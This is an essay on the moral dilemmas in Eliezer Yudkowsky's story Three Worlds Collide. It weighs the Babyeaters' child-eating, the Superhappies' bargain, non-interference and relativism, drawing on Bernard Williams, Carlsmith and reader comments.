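The Confessor thinks numbers like these could outweigh even the extermination of humanity. Yudkowsky himself came close to this view in the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*. Shulman had said he preferred a world of Babyeaters to a universe turned into paperclips. Yudkowsky preferred the paperclips, as long as no sentient beings were being simulated, because of the Babyeater children in their parents' stomachs. When another commenter, Richard Hollerith, proposed a universe of black holes from which nothing interesting could ever develop, Yudkowsky preferred that to the Babyeaters too.

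Hollerith was horrified, holding that suffering is "merely subjective experience" and therefore unimportant, while the loss of all future potential is permanent. He compared suffering to a bad cold, which passes and leaves the future as bright as before. The comparison does not fit the winnowing, because the swallowed children die rather than recover. His point about lost potential is harder to dismiss. A Babyeater civilisation contains art, science, friendship and at least the possibility of change, and a person can think that the children's suffering counts enormously without thinking that an empty universe would be better. The Lady Sensory's argument shows that the suffering counts, but not how to weigh it against everything else.

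### Not knowing and getting used to it

Akon wishes humanity had been alone in the universe. In *Interlude with the Confessor*, the Confessor says he is glad they met the Babyeaters, because otherwise they could not have rescued the children. If the humans had never found out, the children would still exist and would still die in agony. The humans would not have been to blame, but the Confessor says that avoiding blame should not be their aim.

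A commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* recommended that the crew hurry home, mark the area on the star map with a warning about dragons, and pretend that nothing had happened. This would spare the humans a terrible decision but do nothing for the children. It could seem like a solution only to someone who thought the problem was the humans' distress rather than the children's suffering.

The Confessor and Akon then argue about what humanity would have done if no stronger species had turned up. Akon is sure it would have done whatever it took to save the children, since the Lord Pilot and the Lady Sensory were ready to leave human society over it. The Confessor replies that people react this way when they first hear the news, and that talk is easy. Once they had worked out what it would take to invade every Babyeater world, they would wait for someone else to act first, and before long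 the deaths would seem deplorable but normal. He speaks from experience of ancient Earth, where he grew up. The police there barely investigated when someone beat his brother almost to death, and he did not protest as his four grandparents withered and died, because he thought it was normal.

Neither man can prove his case. Akon's evidence comes from the first day, when even the Confessor would expect outrage. The Confessor's evidence comes from a poorer and more violent society that ended centuries ago, and he himself says that humanity has since put itself in order. But the next chapter gives the Confessor some support. When the crew finds a way to save humanity from the Superhappies, even the Pilot and the Lady Sensory overlook that it would abandon the children until Akon reminds them. They are terrified rather than complacent, but their lapse shows how quickly people can forget a sincere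 vow.

Some readers recognised themselves in the Confessor's description. One said the dialogue had made them notice how often they made excuses. Another, who would have left the Babyeater children to their fate, remarked that they already bought ice cream instead of saving starving children in Africa. Ellis recalled growing up among fundamentalist Christians who were hardly troubled by the idea that other people would suffer in hell for ever. People can evidently get used to almost anything, but that gives no reason to think the suffering matters less.

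### The comparison with wild animals

Many animals also have far more young than can survive. Carlsmith discusses the Babyeaters alongside real examples of cruelty in nature, including a mother crab eating her young as they swarm around her and wasp larvae that eat their way out of living caterpillars. He quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who observed that thousands of animals are eaten alive in the time it takes to write a sentence.

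A reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth chapter, dismissed the children by comparing the Babyeaters to lions. The reader said that we don't want to make lions eat vegetables, and that a lion's prey is much more like us than "some crystalline beasts". Another reader suggested sarcastically that humans should exterminate all other life on Earth because eating is so cruel. A commenter on Watts's post told Ellis that concern for the Babyeater children looked like "bullshit" from anyone who wasn't a vegetarian.

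These remarks may reveal an inconsistency, but someone who pities the Babyeater child and ignores the gazelle could resolve it either by no longer pitying the child or by starting to care about the gazelle. Tomasik (2015), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, takes the second course. He argues that suffering probably outweighs happiness in nature, because so many animals have tens or hundreds of young, most of which die early and often painfully, and that humans can do something about it.

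It is uncertain whether suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature overall. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a mathematical proof that it must, but Zach Groff later found a mistake in it, and the two published a correction showing that under their model the balance can go either way. The case against the winnowing does not depend on this balance, because it would be wrong to eat a Babyeater child even if she had had years of happy play before the hunt.

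Unlike a crab, which cannot consider whether to eat her young, the Babyeaters have considered it and could stop. It is therefore reasonable to blame them and not the crab, but this makes no difference to the one being eaten. The victims also differ. A Babyeater child can talk, understands what is about to happen and may take a month to die, whereas it is doubtful how much a newly hatched crab feels at all.

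For mammals and birds that clearly feel pain, the disagreement about intelligence matters again. Someone who condemns the winnowing because its victims can think and speak may consistently leave the gazelle to the lion, but anyone who condemns it because the victims are in agony has to count the gazelle's agony too, even if they conclude that trying to prevent it would do more harm than good.

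## May the humans stop them, and by what means?

Even if the winnowing is as wrong as the crew believes, outsiders may have no right to end it by force, or every means of ending it might be worse than the winnowing itself. The Lord Pilot does not separate these issues when he moves in a few sentences from the children's agony to a plan for war. A government can think a neighbour's laws are cruel and still have no right to invade, and even a government with that right might kill more people than it saved.

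### The humans' options

The Pilot wants to destroy the Babyeater ship so that no warning reaches its home, then fetch an overwhelming army and rescue the children from every Babyeater world. He accepts that many adults would die. The Master of Fandom asks what would happen when the rescued children grew up and wanted to eat their own children, and the Pilot falls silent.

The Pilot soon declares his war anyway and threatens to burn down anyone who stands in his way. The Confessor refuses to let him start a crusade "when you have not said what you are crusading for". He objects that the Pilot has chosen a war without choosing an outcome. The Pilot has to say what he would put in place of the present, whether that means wiping the Babyeaters out or keeping the survivors under human rule for ever, in despair. The Confessor does not claim that force would be wrong, because he regards that judgement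 as outside his office.

Every outcome the crew can think of has a serious objection. If the humans leave the Babyeaters alone, they avoid a war but the children keep dying. If they exterminate the Babyeaters, they kill a species that the Master insists is not evil. They could hardly justify this as saving the children, who would either die with their parents or grow up to pose the same problem. Permanent rule would save each generation's children but imprison them as adults. Akon has some reason to picture the whole species in prison "on suicide watch". The Xenopsychologist thinks even peaceful persuasion could be deadly, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would hunt themselves to extinction if they came to see the winnowing as a crime.

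The Pilot then suggests altering the Babyeaters' genes so that they bear one child at a time. The Xenopsychologist answers that they would grow up loathing themselves for being unable to eat babies, and that killing them would be kinder. Her warning deserves some weight, but she has studied the species for one day, and she compares a life of shame with death rather than with the winnowing. Most people would think it better to live as an ashamed adult than to die as a child in a parent's stomach.

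The crew form their best plan after they learn of the Superhappies' biotechnology. They would ask the Superhappies to alter the living children so that they never want to eat their young, and they would sterilise the adults. They would imprison any adults who would not surrender and could not be sterilised. If prison cost too much, they would kill most of these adults and keep enough alive to pass their culture on to the children. This plan answers the Master's question about the children's future, though it would do terrible harm to their parents. Several of the crew notice that the Superhappies could do the same to humans.

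### Akon's refusal to fire first

Akon will not attack the Babyeater ship, and he explains why with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Here, cooperating means holding fire. Either ship could strike first. In the opening scene of *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the Pilot warns that the aliens could knock out the human shields and let the heat of the nova roast the crew.

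Textbook versions of the prisoner's dilemma often invite us to sympathise with both prisoners, which makes cooperation look attractive. Akon faces a harder case, because the other side wants something he finds monstrous and mutual cooperation hardly seems fair. He thinks the logic is the same, since both crews will attack if each treats the justice of its own cause as a reason to attack.

The Pilot objects that the Babyeaters have left their shields down only because shields would not save them from a much stronger ship. Akon replies that they could have destroyed the human ship and fled, hoping that no others would follow. Although they had their whole species to protect, they still held their fire after learning that humans do not eat babies.

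This is a good reason not to shoot at a crew that has trusted you, but it does not show that humans must tolerate the winnowing. The truce is between two ships, and the children are not party to it. Humans could let the Babyeater ship go home, announce their intentions, and fight later if they had to. They would lose the advantage of surprise, which might lead to many deaths, but they would not have betrayed anyone.

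### The Superhappies make the same case against humans

The Superhappies feel what others feel, and nearly all of their crew collapse when they learn about the Babyeater children. The Lady 3rd, who takes command and speaks for them, then says that humans prefer the absence of pain but did not abolish it when they acquired the technology. Akon protests that humans chose to keep pain. She answers that choice matters less to the Superhappies than to humans, and that human children have not chosen pain anyway, since when they feel it "they only call for it to stop".

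The Lady 3rd's argument closely follows the one the Lady Sensory made about the Babyeaters. Neither accepts that the adults' wishes justify what the children go through. She says that human children somewhat resemble the young of her own kind, as the Xenopsychologist likened Babyeater children to human ones. Akon reflects that human life "doesn't seem that bad from in here", as an adult Babyeater might say of the winnowing.

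Humans cannot win this argument by force. The crew estimates that the Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, and their ship is growing quickly enough to split in two every thirty-five hours. Yudkowsky would deny that greater intelligence also gives them the authority to decide, and Carlsmith explains why in his essay on deep atheism. Deep atheism is mistrust of nature and of intelligence itself, as well as of God. On this view, a mind can use intelligence to get what it values, but not to learn what it should value. Carlsmith contrasts this with a kind of moral realism on which sufficiently intelligent aliens would agree with us about morality, as they would about mathematics. A realist of this kind might treat the Superhappies' verdict as evidence that humans are wrong about pain.

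Akon comes close to the mistrust called deep atheism when he concludes that nearly every species humans meet will be horrible by human standards. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) observes that personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality can produce such mistrust, often through emotion and instinct rather than scientific belief. Akon reaches his conclusion after a dreadful day and from only two species, which are weak evidence about the rest of the universe. Nielsen also explores a more hopeful attitude he calls "optimistic cosmism".

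### The bargain

The Lady 3rd proposes that all three species change, each receiving something for what it gives up. The Babyeaters would still eat their young, but only before the young became sentient. The Superhappies could give these young an instinct to flee and scream, and a few simple spoken protests, while delaying self-awareness until after the hunt. Humans and Superhappies would compensate the Babyeaters by bearing extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they became sentient.

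Humans and Babyeaters would also give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour, make art that the others enjoyed and learn to want more complex pleasures. They would also give humans the Superhappy form of love, in which partners share thoughts during sex. The Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to refuse and intends to change them by force. She hopes humans will be more reasonable, but the Xenopsychologist doubts they have a choice.

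Akon remarks that this is more than humans were going to offer the Babyeaters, since the crew had never thought of compensating them. He also believes the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side. When a reader asked why the Superhappies adopt some Babyeater values even after the Babyeaters turn them down, Yudkowsky answered that the Superhappies are being nice.

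Other readers thought the bargain much less fair. One asked how the Superhappies could call an offer adequate when they had written it themselves and the Babyeaters had rejected it. This reader thought they should have kept offering more until the Babyeaters accepted. A commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* summed up the terms as forcing humans to eat their children and like it, in exchange for art and jokes, and wondered how many more species the Superhappies could blend with before they stopped being super happy.

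The demand for acceptable compensation is reasonable when people are giving up something of their own. Humans who value their capacity for sorrow can reasonably say that no amount of Superhappy art would make up for losing it. The demand is less reasonable for the winnowing, because the children's lives do not belong to the adults. Someone who stops a killing does not normally owe the killer anything, and more children would die while the adults held out for a better offer.

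For those children, the bargain is better than anything the humans devised, because nobody sentient dies and the adults keep a version of their central rite. The adults might still find the rite hollow. Their doctrine praises parents for overcoming their love for a child, and it is hard to see what love a parent would have to overcome to eat something that only behaved like a child.

### Would it be better to leave each other alone?

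Humans who want to stop the winnowing but keep their own pain need a principle that permits intervention against the Babyeaters but not against humans. Non-interference forbids both. In the 2019 LessWrong discussion of the story, one reader took its message to each species to be "stick to your own and let others live the way they are used to". The reader argued that customs drift apart in any large society, so people who feel they must correct every abhorrent custom will always be fighting one another. The reader also thought that real humans would condemn the Babyeaters and do nothing, since they sleep soundly while children suffer abuse a mile away.

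Another participant replied that humans have laws against such abuse and enforce them, though with limited resources, and that the winnowing might be larger in scale than all human crime. This participant also asked whether the argument was a prediction or a recommendation. The first reader decided it was a prediction, so the argument gives no reason to think the humans *should* leave the Babyeaters alone.

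A third participant recommended that civilisations deal with one another only on terms to which both consent. The participant argued that if the Superhappies may change humans by force, then humans may treat them as mortal enemies, and the Babyeaters may treat humans the same way. Requiring consent would prevent a great deal of war, but it treats each civilisation as a single party that can consent for all its members, including the Babyeater children, who have not consented.

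Some people defend non-interference by appealing to relativism, as the Master of Fandom seems about to do when he says that you can't impose human standards on aliens. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought this a plain mistake. Williams (1972), in *Morality*, describes a "vulgar" relativism that makes three claims:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. What is right for a society is whatever helps that society to function or survive.
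3. It is therefore wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The third claim lays down a rule for all societies, so it uses "wrong" in a sense that the first claim rules out. A consistent relativist could say only that interference is wrong for a particular society. If humans' moral code requires them to rescue alien children, a relativist has no neutral standard for objecting. As Williams puts it, if societies disagree about morality, they can also disagree about how to treat other societies' morals.

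Williams also considers the Spanish soldiers who reached Mexico with Cortés and were horrified by the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed people. He thinks it would be absurd to call their horror merely parochial. The claim that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico is also a non-relative moral judgement, and it doesn't settle what they should have done once there. Trespassing does not oblige a burglar to stand by if he finds the householder trying to murder somebody.

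None of this makes intervention wise. Williams stresses that many people have interfered without understanding, and often more brutally than anything they were trying to stop. He also allows that losing a central practice can leave people alive but without roots or hope, which is what the Xenopsychologist fears for the Babyeaters. That would matter a great deal, but Williams says we cannot settle the decision by such facts alone. His argument also does not refute someone who holds non-interference as an ordinary moral principle, without relativism, though that person still has to explain why the principle should protect the adults and not the children.

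### Treating the weak as we want the strong to treat us

One reader of the third chapter opposed a war on the Babyeaters because the next species to disapprove of humanity might be stronger than us, and asked how we would want that species to deal with us. The reader also doubted that humans could win without exterminating the Babyeaters, and pointed out that countries do not usually go to war over female circumcision abroad.

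What this principle requires depends on how we describe the act. Few humans would want a stronger species to remake them whenever it disliked their values. But if some human society ate its ten-year-olds, many of us, and certainly the ten-year-olds, would want a stronger species to stop it. The principle therefore allows some rescues, but it counts heavily against the crew's plan to sterilise or imprison the adults and give them nothing, treatment that hardly any human would accept from the Superhappies. The Superhappies do rather well by this standard, since they are willing to change too.

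### Protecting unwilling victims

Under the most promising principle, the case for intervening depends on what happens to the victims rather than on how strange the aliens' values are. Carlsmith (2024) develops this principle in *Being nicer than Clippy*. Clippy is an imagined AI that wants only paperclips and would kill everyone to make more. Carlsmith contrasts it with a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money filling their own warehouses with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but a liberal society leaves them alone. He calls a wish to control what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference".

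A person's own sphere does not include the power to torture someone inside it. Parents may not abuse their children in the privacy of their home, and a national border does not protect a government that commits genocide. Carlsmith argues that outsiders who intervene in such cases cross one boundary to stop the violation of another. He notes that Yudkowsky chose aliens who eat conscious, suffering children rather than aliens who merely waste their resources on paperclips. If humans met a peaceful species of paperclip makers, Carlsmith thinks they should mostly leave it alone. He applies the same distinction to AI systems. A difference in values is not enough to exclude peaceful, cooperative systems from a share in society, but he does not extend this to systems that want to murder or torture.

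On this principle, humans may stop the winnowing, but the Superhappies may not abolish embarrassment and heartbreak among human adults who want to keep them. Human children are harder to exempt, because they also suffer without having agreed to it. Preventing a broken finger justifies less force than stopping the winnowing, because a finger heals and the winnowing kills. But under the same principle, the Superhappies still have a legitimate complaint when humans only partly numb a screaming child's hand.

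A reader of the fifth chapter suggested a remedy that would meet this complaint. The Superhappies could alter humans to feel no pain by default but let them switch it on. Children would no longer suffer for a philosophy they had not adopted, and adults could keep their pain. Some humans would hate even this, but it is much less than the Superhappies demand. Another reader, Aleksei, wanted to let human infants leave their parents and join the Superhappies. Someone replied that infants take too long to become able to consent.

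The principle also limits what humans may do. They may take the children out of danger, but they may not punish the adults for their beliefs or remake their whole culture. They would still have to do something about the next generation, and altering the children's future desires is a drastic step, even to protect the young those children will later have. Carlsmith admits that such boundaries raise difficult questions and that his view is not neutral. The Babyeaters could say that the boundary runs around the tribe rather than each child. The best answer is that the child is the one who feels the pain and runs from it.

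### What the two endings mean for the Babyeaters

Akon tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept her offer. She asks whether he is allied with the Babyeater ship, he says no without thinking, and the Superhappies destroy it at once. She explains that they had promised the ship nothing, and that destroying it will make it easier to sweep through the Babyeater worlds. The humans have kept Akon's truce, but it has not protected the Babyeater crew, who trusted him. He also tells her that he will not warn the other Babyeaters.

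In the "Normal Ending", the Superhappies expect to transform the Babyeaters within several weeks and then come to change humanity. They arrive in ships of shifting crystal, which both humans and Babyeaters would find beautiful. Although the children are safe, the adults have lost the choice they refused to give up. Many humans have killed themselves rather than change, and some parents have also killed their children.

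The "True Ending" depends on the layout of the starlines, the wormholes that link one star to another. The three species meet in the nova system. One starline connects it to the human colony of Huygens, and the route to Earth goes through Huygens. The ship's Engineer has learned from the Babyeaters' scientific data how to make a star explode, which destroys every starline attached to it. The Pilot first proposes blowing up the nova system's main star. That would cut all three species off from one another and leave nobody able to reach the children.

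The Confessor instead stuns Akon, takes the ship back to Huygens and destroys the star there. This closes the only known route to Earth but leaves the junction intact, so the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters. The story doesn't show them arriving, but nothing has happened to change their plan. Huygens's fifteen billion inhabitants have less than four hours to evacuate, so only a small fraction of them can escape.

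Readers disagreed about whether destroying Huygens was worth fifteen billion deaths. Tyrrell could not see how anyone would prefer those deaths to the Superhappies' bargain. Grant replied that far more humans might live elsewhere, so suicides under the bargain could outnumber the dead of Huygens. Psy-Kosh would have accepted the bargain, provided that the change left the rest of the human mind intact and the eaten infants had never been conscious. He also thought that destroying Huygens meant defecting against a species that had cooperated. Another reader answered that this was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, since the humans preferred mutual hostility to cooperation on these terms.

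Julian Morrison called the ending a win for both humans and Babyeaters, and a loss only for the Superhappies. One reader reminded Morrison of the dead at Huygens, and another mentioned the human children, who would go on suffering pain the adults had chosen for them.
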